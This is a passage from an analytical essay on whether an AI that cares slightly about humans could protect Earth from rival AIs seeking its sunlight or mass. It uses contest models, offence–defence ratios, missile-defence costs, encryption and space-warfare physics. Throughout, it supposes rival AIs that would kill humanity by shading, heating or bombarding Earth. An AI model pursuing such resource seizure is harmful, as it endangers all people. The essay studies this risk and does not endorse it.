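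A slight preference for human survival would not justify such a war, since half of an AI's resources is 500 million times a billionth of them. But the caring AI would have to fight for its own sake even if there were no humans. Its concern for humans affects only what it does beyond that, and it would take very little extra risk for them. An AI with a V_g of a billionth would abandon Earth if defending the planet added much more than one in a billion to its risk of losing everything.

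So it matters a great deal whether a fight over Earth would stay limited to Earth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a reason it might spread. Winning a war can weaken an enemy for good, which a series of short-term settlements cannot do, so a side that gives enough weight to the future may fight even when settling would leave it better off today. This is a problem for the argument from price, because only a patient AI would regard the delay from sparing Earth as negligible, and the same patience could lead AIs into a war over everything.

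### When money runs out, and when differences decide

The result that wealth is irrelevant assumes that both sides have enough to spend as much as they want. In a fight over Earth alone, the caring AI always does, because it spends at most a quarter of V_g, and V_g cannot exceed its total wealth. The rival's best spending can exceed its wealth, but only if the defender cares a lot, has a strong advantage, or is much richer. However valuable the prize, the rival never wants to spend more than kV_g, because spending more would be wasteful against such a weak defence.

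*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* models two nations that have equal military skill and value a prize equally. Their wealth has no effect on the outcome until the prize is worth more than four times what the poorer nation owns. Beyond that point, the poorer nation spends everything and still falls behind. If the prize is worth more than four times what either nation owns, both spend everything, and their chances of winning are proportional to their wealth.

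AIs could be in that position early on, since Earth's sunlight would be worth thousands of times the whole power supply of a rival with an industry the size of humanity's today. Suppose an AI as rich as the rival would give up half its resources to save humans, and k is 10. The rival would like to spend about five times what it owns, so it spends everything it has. The caring AI responds by spending about 12 percent of its resources, and humans have a 55 percent chance of surviving. If the rival were twice as rich, that chance would fall to 37 percent, so survival depends on the rival's power in this case. If the caring AI would give up only a billionth of its resources, the rival could win easily with a tiny part of its budget, and its wealth would again make no difference.

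Protection cost also depends on how spending affects the chance of winning. In the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending. He thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference formula, in his view, was better for fights where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

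In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with the larger stake spends about 66 and has a 93.3 percent chance of winning, while the other spends nothing and has a 6.7 percent chance. The ratio formula would give 80 and 20 percent for the same stakes. A caring AI with the larger stake would therefore protect humans better here than under the ratio formula. If it had the smaller stake, it would spend nothing and leave humans a 6.7 percent chance. If both stakes are low enough, neither side spends anything and humans have only an even chance.

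Total wealth doesn't appear in this version either, so the main result doesn't depend on the ratio formula, though the exact percentages do. Corchón criticizes some difference formulas because counting spending in cents instead of dollars changes the odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas, even for human wars.

They also describe a variant in which a fight can end in a draw, as if nature were a third party with its own weapons. If humans survive a draw, those weapons effectively add to the defender's. If distance or other natural obstacles are equivalent to at least V_r units of spending, the rival would stay away even if nobody defended Earth.

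### More rivals and more allies

Extra rivals do less harm than one might expect if they are also competing with each other for Earth. Corchón's formulas cover any number of contestants. With n identical rivals, and x standing for kV_g ÷ V_r, the chance that the caring AI wins is

p = (nx − n + 1) ÷ (nx + 1).

For the AI with a billionth of care and a prize of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, x is 2.2. Before counting sustenance, its chance of winning is 69 percent against one rival, 63 percent against two and 57 percent against ten, and it never falls below 55 percent however many rivals there are. Each new rival adds to the attack but makes Earth a less attractive target for the other rivals, which now have to beat the newcomer as well.

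If an AI values humans less than a rival values Earth, humans' chance of survival has no such floor. If x is one-half, the AI gives humans a one in three chance against a single rival, but drops out of the contest against two. The floor also disappears if every rival can enjoy the full benefit of success. If ten AIs would each gain V_r from humans being gone, and they fought as one, their combined stake would be ten times as large and humans' chance of survival would be 18 percent.

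If ten AIs each have a V_g of a billionth, they could pool their defences and act like a single AI with ten times the stake, which would raise the survival chance from 69 to 96 percent. About 45 of them could reach 99 percent. But each would prefer to leave the defending to the others. Corchón shows that when members of a group contribute voluntarily, and each extra unit costs the same as the last, the group's total effort does not depend on how many members it has. In that case, ten caring AIs that decided separately would together provide no more protection than one. If the cost of each extra unit rises with an AI's spending, a larger group spends more in total, although each member contributes less. Many AIs that each care slightly about humans would therefore be much more useful to them if those AIs could make binding agreements.

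### Many fronts, where one breach is enough

A rival might be able to kill people in several separate ways, such as blocking the sunlight, diverting an asteroid or releasing a pathogen. The defender must stop every attack, because the rival needs only one to succeed. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found that this puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts to defend, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if it has the advantage on each one, and it sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

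Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the formulas for this contest and proved that it has only one equilibrium. With n fronts, the defender always fights if its stake is at least n − 1 times the attacker's. It then holds each front with the probability it would have in a single fight, so its chance of holding them all is

(V_g ÷ (V_g + V_r))ⁿ

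when k is 1. If its stake is smaller than that, it fights only some of the time.

With a billionth of care and Earth's sunlight as the prize, again before counting sustenance, humans' chance of survival is 69 percent with one front, 48 percent with two and 33 percent with three. With four fronts, the caring AI starts to surrender, about a quarter of the time, and the chance falls to 23 percent. It is 9 percent with ten fronts and less than 1 percent with a hundred. With n fronts, the ceiling on spending is n times its one-front level of V_r ÷ k, and the care needed for 99 percent safety rises in almost the same proportion. With ten fronts, that level of safety would require a V_g nearly a thousand times V_r.

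Kovenock and colleagues also tested the theory on 96 students, who attacked or defended four targets for money. The defender's prize was 200 francs in the experiment's own currency, and the attacker's was 40 or 80. As predicted, when the attacker's prize was larger, attackers spent more and won more often, while defenders spent less. This supports the idea that spending follows the prize, at least among people in a laboratory. But both sides spent more than the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that attackers would spread their forces over all four targets when chance played a large part in each fight, but more than half the time they attacked at most one.

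Fronts can also come one after another, because a rival that fails to take Earth may be able to try again. A defence that stops each attempt with 99 percent probability has only about a 37 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts. Complete deterrence avoids this problem because the rival never makes a first attempt.

The advantage would shift to the defender if humans also lived in many places beyond Earth and a rival wanted all of them dead. The defender would then need to hold only one refuge for the species to survive. But a rival that wanted Earth's sunlight or rock could ignore the other settlements, take the planet and kill the people living on it.

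## How the cost of defence grows as attacks grow

The contest model uses the same exchange ratio k at every scale of conflict, but real defences vary more. Some have to grow as fast as the attack, while others need about the same resources against a weak attacker as against an overwhelming one. An AI with a tiny budget for human survival could provide the second kind much more easily.

Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence–defence balance*. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, which is k applied to land wars.

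### The average ratio and the ratio at the margin

Suppose a country builds a radar network for $10 billion and buys interceptors for $1 million each, and each interceptor stops one $2 million enemy missile. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, it spends $200 million and the defender spends $10.1 billion, so the average exchange ratio (the attacker's spending divided by the defender's) is about 0.02. But each further missile costs the attacker $2 million and the defender only $1 million, so the marginal ratio is 2. At 10,000 missiles, each side has spent $20 billion and the average ratio has risen to 1.

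More generally, let A be what the attacker spends and D what the defender must spend to stay equally safe. If the defence has a fixed cost F and then needs c more for each unit of attack,

D = F + cA.

The average ratio is A ÷ (F + cA), and the marginal ratio is 1 ÷ c. Both matter to a caring AI. Its level of care V_g limits its total spending, so a large F could rule out a defence that is very efficient at the margin. The marginal ratio determines how much more the AI must spend when a rival spends more on attack. If the rival would never spend more than its prize V_r, full deterrence requires spending F + cV_r, which equals the earlier ceiling of V_r ÷ k when F is zero.

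### Why attackers can gain at first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance often depends on how much each side spends, not only on the ratio between them. Many definitions of the balance assume that only the ratio matters, so that if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million just offsets $2 million. A wall along a whole border, for example, takes twice as much material as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as hard to overcome, because an attacker can go around the half wall.

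They model a ground invasion across a border with N points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces on a few points, but can fit at most M units at each, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make easy targets. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's forces there.

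One of their examples has ten points, a limit of one unit per point and a B of 2. If both sides have one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. If both sides have two units, 1.2 get through. The amount that gets through is still 1.2 with three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five.

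Garfinkel and Dafoe describe *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, in which extra forces help the attacker exploit gaps when spending is low, but help the defender once it has covered nearly every point. With few gaps left, the defender's local advantage decides the outcome.

The same formula implies that a weak defender can hold off a much stronger attacker. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker would need more than one unit at a single point to break through, which is more than it can fit there. An attacker with a thousand units would therefore do no better than one with five. Beyond NM ÷ B units of defence, protection no longer depends on the attacker's power.

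This result requires limits on the number of ways to attack and on the force the attacker can bring to each one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet the conditions for their scaling pattern, but missile defence probably doesn't. Their model also has only one round, so it leaves out repeated waves of attack.

It is hard to tell which side of the peak a fight over Earth would be on. A rival that put as much power into an attack as Earth receives in sunlight would be using thousands of times as much as humanity does today. A defender with similar resources might be able to cover every approach to the planet, or there might be so many possible attacks that gaps would remain. Further growth in the AIs wouldn't settle the question, because Earth would still receive the same amount of sunlight, and the amount worth spending on it wouldn't change.

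### Can the balance be measured?

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reviews a long dispute over whether the offence–defence balance is a useful idea. Some critics argue that nobody can measure the ratio of spending between attacker and defender, and would rather count something concrete, such as attacker casualties per unit of territory taken. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article partly to answer the objection that the balance can't be measured.

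In a deeper objection that Blagden describes, the political scientist Keir Lieber argues that mobility and firepower each help both sides, though theorists have usually assumed that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Defenders need mobility to rush reinforcements to a threatened point, and attackers need firepower to break through. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by freeing troops to fight elsewhere. Lieber concludes that the balance between offence and defence explains little about why states go to war.

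Blagden agrees that the offence-defence balance is not an independent cause of war, but thinks it would be absurd to deny that states consider how hard an attack would be. He argues that the balance exists only for a particular technology, used by particular people in a particular place. In 1940, for example, the German army overran France with relative ease but could not do the same across the English Channel.

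On this view, each way of harming humans in a war between AIs has its own k, which may change as technology does. *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes, 2021) describes several such changes. Castles favoured defenders until states developed both cannon and the economies to produce and supply them. Rifles, artillery and trenches later gave defenders the advantage from late in the American Civil War until near the end of the First World War, although commanders who had not understood this kept ordering attacks.

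The cost of defence is easiest to measure for a narrow task with known hardware and prices. Missile defence comes closest to that, although even there analysts disagree about the prices.

### Missiles, drones and interceptors

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set out two tests for a defence against Soviet missiles. It had to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to be cheaper than adding the missiles needed to overcome it (a marginal k above 1). If it failed the second test, the Soviet Union could respond to each new interceptor by building more missiles for less than the interceptor cost.

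The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether the United States could stop a small number of intercontinental missiles from North Korea. One option is to use interceptors in low orbit to hit each missile during the few minutes its engines are burning, before it can release its warhead and any decoys. The interceptors circle the Earth continuously, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away. The study estimated how many interceptors a defender would need to keep at least one within reach of each missile.

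| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel, burns for about 170 seconds) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The physicists assume that every interceptor works and that the missiles carry no countermeasures. Even then, Alaska and some northern cities would be undefended. They put the initial cost of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 billion to $180 billion. They estimate that North Korea could add a missile for about $20 million and that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it, which gives a marginal k of about 0.001. Their cost data date from 2012, and they say cheaper launches could reduce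 the cost of interceptors by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold reduction would raise k to about 0.01, still far short of Nitze's test.

An attacker can also make its missiles harder to intercept by shortening their burn. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres per second and is launched 30 seconds after the missile can reach one with a 190-second burn from 640 kilometres away, but one with a 100-second burn from only 280 kilometres. The area it covers shrinks by a factor of about five, so the defender needs roughly five times as many interceptors.

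Nitze's other test, survival, is also hard for orbiting interceptors to pass. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that undefended interceptors would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons that would destroy them. Hammes is more optimistic about satellites in general, because an attacker now has to hit many small, replaceable ones to disrupt a service such as communications. Interceptors benefit less from being numerous, because an attacker that clears one patch of sky for a few minutes can launch through it while the surviving interceptors are elsewhere.

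The latest official estimate for a much larger system supports the same conclusion. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with broadly the capabilities he asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, about $720 billion of that would pay for 7,800 interceptor satellites. Each satellite would last five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

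TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the whole space layer could engage ten targets at once. That works out to 780 satellites and $72 billion per target, and the $72 billion is 3,600 times the physicists' price for a missile. This ratio isn't directly comparable with their marginal ratio of 1,000 because it is an average that includes development and two decades of replacements.

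The CBO's total is six times the government's own forecast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026), and the system would still probably fail against an all-out attack. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, had already rejected such estimates, complaining that outside groups take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out" (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). He may be right that new satellites will be cheaper, but each target would still require hundreds of them because the time available is short and the satellites keep moving.

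The difficulty of defence depends partly on what counts as success. Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation against Russia's new Sarmat missiles would cost about $4 billion if it only had to hit each missile before the last warhead separated. Most of the warheads would still get through. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* gives the claimed success rate of Israel's Iron Dome against short-range rockets as 80 to 90 percent, which can save many lives when the rockets carry conventional explosives but would be a disaster against nuclear warheads.

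When a single failure is fatal, defence has to grow slightly faster than the attack. Suppose each interceptor has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping a warhead it can reach, and the defender wants a 99 percent chance of stopping them all. Ten warheads require three interceptors each. A hundred require four each, because more warheads mean more chances for one to get through, and a thousand require five each. As the attack grows a hundredfold, from 10 warheads to 1,000, the defence therefore grows about 167-fold, from 30 interceptors to 5,000.

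Defence against drones has had similarly poor ratios, but defenders have found these ratios easier to improve. Common estimates in 2025 put the price of a Shahed, the attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, at $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor cost about $4 million. If a defender fired one Patriot at each drone, k would be around 0.01. Ukraine therefore began using small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If it took three of them, at $5,000 each, to bring down a $35,000 Shahed, k would be about 2.3.

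Although the attacking drone is the same in both cases, k differs by a factor of more than 200. So a bad exchange ratio may only mean that the defender is using the wrong weapon. A cheap substitute is harder to find against intercontinental missiles, because an interceptor has to reach a very fast target in minutes. Stein and colleagues report that the United States will pay almost $30 million in 2027 for each SM-3 Block IIA, an existing ship-launched interceptor. That is more than the physicists' estimate of the cost of an entire intercontinental missile.

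### Encryption and proofs about software

Encryption is at the other extreme. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker who knows nothing about the key can try every possible one until one works (a brute-force search). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the key's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the attacker's effort. If the attacker acquires a thousand times as many computers, ten more bits restore the original level of safety.

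With the Advanced Encryption Standard, a very widely used cipher, a little extra computation by the user makes an attacker's search far longer. The 256-bit version scrambles each block of data in 14 rounds, compared with 10 for the 128-bit version, so the user's computer does about 40 percent more work, while the attacker has to search 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as many keys.

Even an AI with all the energy of a star could not finish that search. An ordinary computer must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules to erase one bit of information at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. If testing a key took only that much energy, trying every 256-bit key would use the Sun's entire output for nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years. All the starlight of the Milky Way would supply enough energy in about 2.6 billion years. A quantum computer could search in far fewer steps, about the square root of the number of keys,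 but doubling the length of the key would cancel that advantage.

These figures apply only to brute force. A longer key does not stop a rival from finding a mathematical weakness in the cipher, stealing the key or tricking somebody into revealing it.

Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in software, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model covers these attacks. A program contains N undiscovered flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. An attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. Once the defender has found and repaired all ten, the attacker has none, however long it searches, but it is difficult for the defender to know that it has found every flaw.

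A mathematical proof can provide that assurance. In *formal verification*, a programmer writes a specification, which states exactly what the software must or must not do, and proves that the code always satisfies it. A program checks every step of the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an early success, CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C programming language. A compiler turns human-written code into instructions a machine can run. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

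AI can make writing proofs much cheaper. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are well suited to this work because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He expected writing the right specification to become the hard part.

Suppose a programmer has proved that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs in a single thread (one sequence of instructions). Even an attacker a million times more capable than the programmer could not find an input that causes such a crash under these conditions, because none exists.

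But the proof does not cover longer inputs, several threads running at once, or wrong answers that the program gives without crashing. It also doesn't protect against a stolen password, a chip that behaves differently from its description, or an attacker who destroys the computer.

In the formula D = F + cA, a proof has a fixed cost F, and c is zero for every attack within its assumptions. The average exchange ratio therefore grows without limit as attackers become stronger. If AI reduces F far enough, even a defender with very little to spend could afford a proof.

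### Where human bodies fall

Verified software is cheap to defend because its owner controls how it works. The owner can rewrite code that is hard to prove safe, restrict the inputs it accepts, and reuse the same proof against every attack. The defenders of a city under missile attack have none of these advantages. The attacker chooses the time and direction, each shot uses up an interceptor, and the people who die if one fails cannot be replaced.

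Biological humans are much more like the city. The human body has no design specification, and nobody can rewrite it to remove its weaknesses. It has to take in air, water and food, any of which can carry a poison or a pathogen, and it dies if it gets too hot or too cold. To prove that a person was safe, a defender would need a complete list of what an attacker could do to a living body and a way to make every item on it impossible. No such list exists, and a rival with better science than the defender could keep finding new attacks.

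How people live makes some difference to how hard they are to defend. A sealed shelter has fewer ways in than an open planet, and a good air filter can stop many pathogens unknown to its maker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the shelter reduces N, perhaps to few enough points that a defender could cover them all. Humans on a sunlit Earth share one atmosphere, depend on crops that need light, and live on a planet whose position anyone can calculate centuries ahead.

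A caring AI could encrypt uploads, run them on verified software and store copies in many places, so that one successful attack would not kill anyone permanently. Uploads would still need computers and power, and verifying the software would not protect either from physical attack. Copies would help mainly because a rival would have to find and destroy all of them.

Proofs and encryption could also protect humans by preventing a rival from taking over the machines that guard them. But the rival could secure its own weapons in the same way. The caring AI could then no longer break into those weapons and switch them off, which might have been its cheapest defence. Both sides would have to rely on physical force, where the exchange ratio may be much worse for the defender.

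The value of k matters a great deal to an AI with a V_g of a billionth. In the simplest contest over Earth's sunlight, before counting the cost of sustaining humans, their chance of survival is 69 percent if k is 1 and about 0.2 percent if k is 0.001, as in the American Physical Society's estimate. That estimate is for nuclear missiles crossing one planet in about 40 minutes, so it may be far too pessimistic for an attack across the solar system, which would give the defender much longer to respond.

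## Defending Earth inside a settled solar system

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a war between two galaxies would strongly favour the defender. If distance helped just as much inside the solar system, a caring AI might protect Earth with far fewer resources than its rivals would need to attack it. But unlike Earth, the defender in Millidge's argument can scatter and keep moving.

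### War between galaxies

Millidge imagined a civilisation in Andromeda attacking one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls its whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows. The attacker can fire lasers, launch very fast projectiles or send invasion ships. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, presented Millidge's argument in a 2026 video.

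A laser fired from Andromeda gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But when the beam arrives, the attacker's information about the target is 5 million years old, because light takes 2.5 million years to travel each way. Stars move predictably enough that the attacker can still hit them, but a habitat that occasionally changes course could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

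A projectile can steer as it approaches, but it travels slower than light. If it moved at 90 percent of light speed, a defender that saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender could use a laser to blind its sensors, burn off some of its surface and push it slightly sideways, and it would then probably hit nothing, even if it wasn't destroyed. Invasion ships have to brake at their destination, and for thousands of years their exhaust would show the defender exactly where they were.

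An attacker would therefore probably use more resources than it could gain. Wiblin adds that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying at home and using up its own galaxy. This form of deterrence, called deterrence by denial, works only if the defender has prepared.

The same weapons would devastate an unprepared planet. Millidge and Wiblin suppose that a galaxy's lasers could deliver 10³⁵ watts to one target, and say this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the lasers would need about two milliseconds, several hundred times longer than they say.

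The lasers would also be harder to build than Millidge assumed, because light spreads out as it travels. A mirror of width D sends light of wavelength λ into a spot whose radius at distance L is about

r = 1.22 × λL ÷ D.

An unsigned online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, applies this standard formula to Millidge's argument. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would light up a spot 29 million kilometres in radius. Narrowing the spot to 300 kilometres would take a mirror, or a set of mirrors acting as one, about 100 million kilometres across, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a size at least a thousand times larger.

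The critique also disputes that deflecting a projectile is easy, estimating that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even if that is right, the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules at 90 percent of light speed, so the attacker has used around a million times as much energy as the defender. The critique accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies, and its point about spreading light strengthens Millidge's conclusion.

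### Earth as a fixed target

Millidge's defender survives by splitting up into billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits, so that attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin says this doesn't describe humans, who all live on one planet with a predictable orbit. He counts planets like Earth among the fixed targets that lasers would devastate. Millidge thought defence would have only a small advantage even in a war between neighbouring solar systems, and rivals that share the Sun with Earth would be much closer.

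The table shows how the defender's advantages change as the attacker moves closer. The third column applies the formula for how light spreads to a spot the size of Earth. The last column shows how far a habitat could stray from its expected position if it changed its speed by 100 metres per second just after the attacker last observed it.

| Attacker's distance | Age of its information when the beam arrives | Mirror needed to keep the beam on Earth | How far a habitat could stray |
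|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 4.5 million km | 1.7 light-years |
| One light-year | 2 years | 1.8 km | 6 million km |
| Neptune's distance from the Sun | 8 hours | 90 cm | 3,000 km |
| Earth's distance from the Sun | 17 minutes | 3 cm | 100 km |

A mirror three centimetres wide could not handle a powerful beam, but a rival could use a great many larger mirrors, and the spreading of light would no longer limit it. Outdated information about Earth's position would not limit it either, since anyone can calculate where Earth will be in 17 minutes.

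A rival AI with a thousandth of the Sun's output could boil away Earth's oceans in under three hours if it aimed all of that power at Earth and the oceans absorbed it. Taking the planet apart with the same power would need nearly 20 years. A defence that made Earth not worth dismantling might therefore do nothing to keep people alive.

The defender would get no warning of a beam, so it would need either a permanent shield or a way to stop rivals from firing. Stopping them would mean monitoring every large group of mirrors in the solar system, including those that normally send power to factories. The monitoring required would grow with the rivals' industry. If it took even a millionth of the resources it covered, and the rivals had as many resources as the caring AI, a V_g of a billionth would be too small by a factor of a thousand.

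A forum post, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, generalises the point. If an AI could win a war by gathering enough resources, the defenders must hold enough to beat any weapon someone could build from the resources left unclaimed. The post discusses AIs that obey human institutions and stay on Earth because nobody has told them to go into space, but its argument applies equally to a caring AI that leaves the asteroids alone because it has no use for them. A reader replied that a giant laser in space would be thin and fragile, so a defender on Earth could destroy it with a cheap projectile. That might work while the laser was under construction, but a rival that finished several lasers in different places could fire before the projectile arrived.

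Projectiles are easier to stop, provided they are slow. Suppose the defender first sees a rock one light-hour away, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, heading for the centre of Earth at 30 kilometres per second. It will take more than a year to arrive. Changing its sideways speed by 18 centimetres per second is enough to make it miss, ignoring the pull of Earth's gravity.

At 90 percent of light speed the same rock arrives in 67 minutes, but the light that reveals it takes 60 minutes, so the defender has only seven minutes to act. To make the rock miss, the defender has to push it sideways at 16 kilometres per second. That is 640 times the push in the critique's example, because Earth is a much bigger target than a habitat and the warning is shorter. If the energy rises in proportion, the defender still uses only about a two-thousandth of the energy in a billion-kilogram projectile.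 But delivering that energy within seven minutes takes some 900 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. Even a defence that uses far less energy than the attack can therefore be out of reach for an AI with a tiny budget, unless it can divert power from its ordinary industry for a few minutes.

A rival could also guard a slow asteroid against deflection. The online essay *Colder Wars* describes a hypothetical asteroid with lasers dug into its surface, which shoot at anything sent to deflect it. Even if these lasers lost every exchange, they would succeed if they kept the asteroid on course until it hit. The essay leaves open who would win, and adds that an attacker could use an asteroid from someone else's territory, leaving the victim unsure whom to blame. The caring AI could not easily ban the equipment needed for such an attack because, as *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB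 Deflection* points out, anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it.

### What satellites suggest about attack and defence

Military writers have argued about whether space favours attack, using evidence from satellites. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), US Space Force major Brian Goodman says he thinks it increasingly does. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million destroying one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Goodman conservatively puts the ratio of the operation's cost to the satellite's value at one to four. Distance and places to hide usually help defenders on land, but he argues that in orbit, cheaper launches and refuelling are making weapons easier to move, and better tracking is removing the places to hide.

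Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, adds that defenders in space lack fortified positions and nearby supply bases, and concludes that their best defence is an immediate counterattack. However, the army officer Brad Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, thinks the dominance of attack is a misperception. He considers the balance between attack and defence nearly neutral, and expects it to shift towards defence as countries spread their equipment over many more satellites.

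Goodman's example is weak evidence about contested fights, since nobody was defending the satellite, and it involves machines in orbit rather than planets. *Colder Wars* lists several advantages for a planet's defenders: hundreds of metres of rock as armour, oceans to absorb waste heat, and room for bigger lasers than any ship could carry. These would protect the weapons and anyone in a deep bunker, but not crops or people living on the surface.

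If Goodman is right, the rival's mirrors and collectors are as vulnerable as the caring AI's, so whoever shoots first gains a great deal. The caring AI might then have to attack a rival that had done nothing yet, which would be risky to do for the sake of a slight preference.

### Harm without seizing the planet

A rival could kill everyone on Earth by building carelessly nearby, even if it neither wanted Earth nor attacked it.

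A rival might, for example, put its collectors between Earth and the Sun. If they caught a tenth of the sunlight in every direction and sent the energy elsewhere, Earth would cool by about 7 degrees Celsius. As calculated earlier, keeping Earth fully lit through a swarm at Mercury's distance could mean letting 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light escape. A rival that couldn't catch this light farther out would gain that much by ignoring Earth. If V_r is set to this figure in the simplest contest, with V_g at one billionth and k at 1, the chance of human survival falls from 69 percent to 0.007 percent.

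To keep others from shading Earth, a defender must control the orbits between Earth and the Sun, or at least how others use them. An AI that builds closest to the Sun can also weaken its competitors by shading their solar collectors. How hard it is to remove a shade depends on where it is. A single sheet that blocked all of Earth's sunlight from 1.5 million kilometres away would be about 27,000 kilometres wide and probably very thin, so the caring AI could tear holes in it. Removing a swarm of collectors around the Sun would destroy the rival's main power supply and very likely start an all-out war.

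Waste heat could make Earth uninhabitable even if the planet kept all its sunlight. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much of it a planet can produce and stay habitable. Humanity's energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which has a negligible effect on temperature. By their formula, nine doublings of that figure would warm the planet by about 6 degrees, which they say might be enough to make biodiversity collapse. Ten doublings would warm it by 12 degrees and make large areas too hot for humans. Twelve would warm it by about 40 degrees, close to the point where Earth could start losing its oceans.

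This formula applies to energy from fuels and nuclear reactions. Solar power generated on the ground heats the planet less, because it uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam also leave out changes in the atmosphere, which could make the warming worse. A defender would have to limit total energy use on Earth, including its own, because one AI's restraint would achieve little if another kept doubling its use.

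A rival could also heat Earth from space. Six degrees of warming takes about 10¹⁶ watts, which is one part in 36 million of the power of a rival with a thousandth of the Sun's output. A rival could even overheat Earth by accident by building collectors outside Earth's orbit, although they would not shade the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a result by Peters that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would trap heat and warm Earth by 140 degrees. The defender therefore needs some say over what rivals build on both sides of Earth's orbit.

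Debris is a danger because a swarm holds together only while its owner keeps steering it. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated what happens when guidance fails and orbits become random. In a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, a typical collector would hit another within about two months. Each collision can throw out hundreds of fragments that smash more collectors, so the whole swarm could break up in just over two days. In a swarm that covered only 1 percent of the sky, a typical collector would go about 16 years before its first collision. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also finds that a full swarm left alone on random orbits would destroy itself at once.

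How much of the wreckage would reach Earth depends on the orbits. If one part in a billion of a swarm made from half of Mercury fell on Earth, the debris would have more than half the mass of Halley's Comet, mostly in small pieces. To keep Earth safe, somebody has to keep steering every collector, whoever owns it. This limits how the caring AI can fight. Breaking a rival's swarm may be easy, but the fragments could hit Earth and the caring AI's own collectors.

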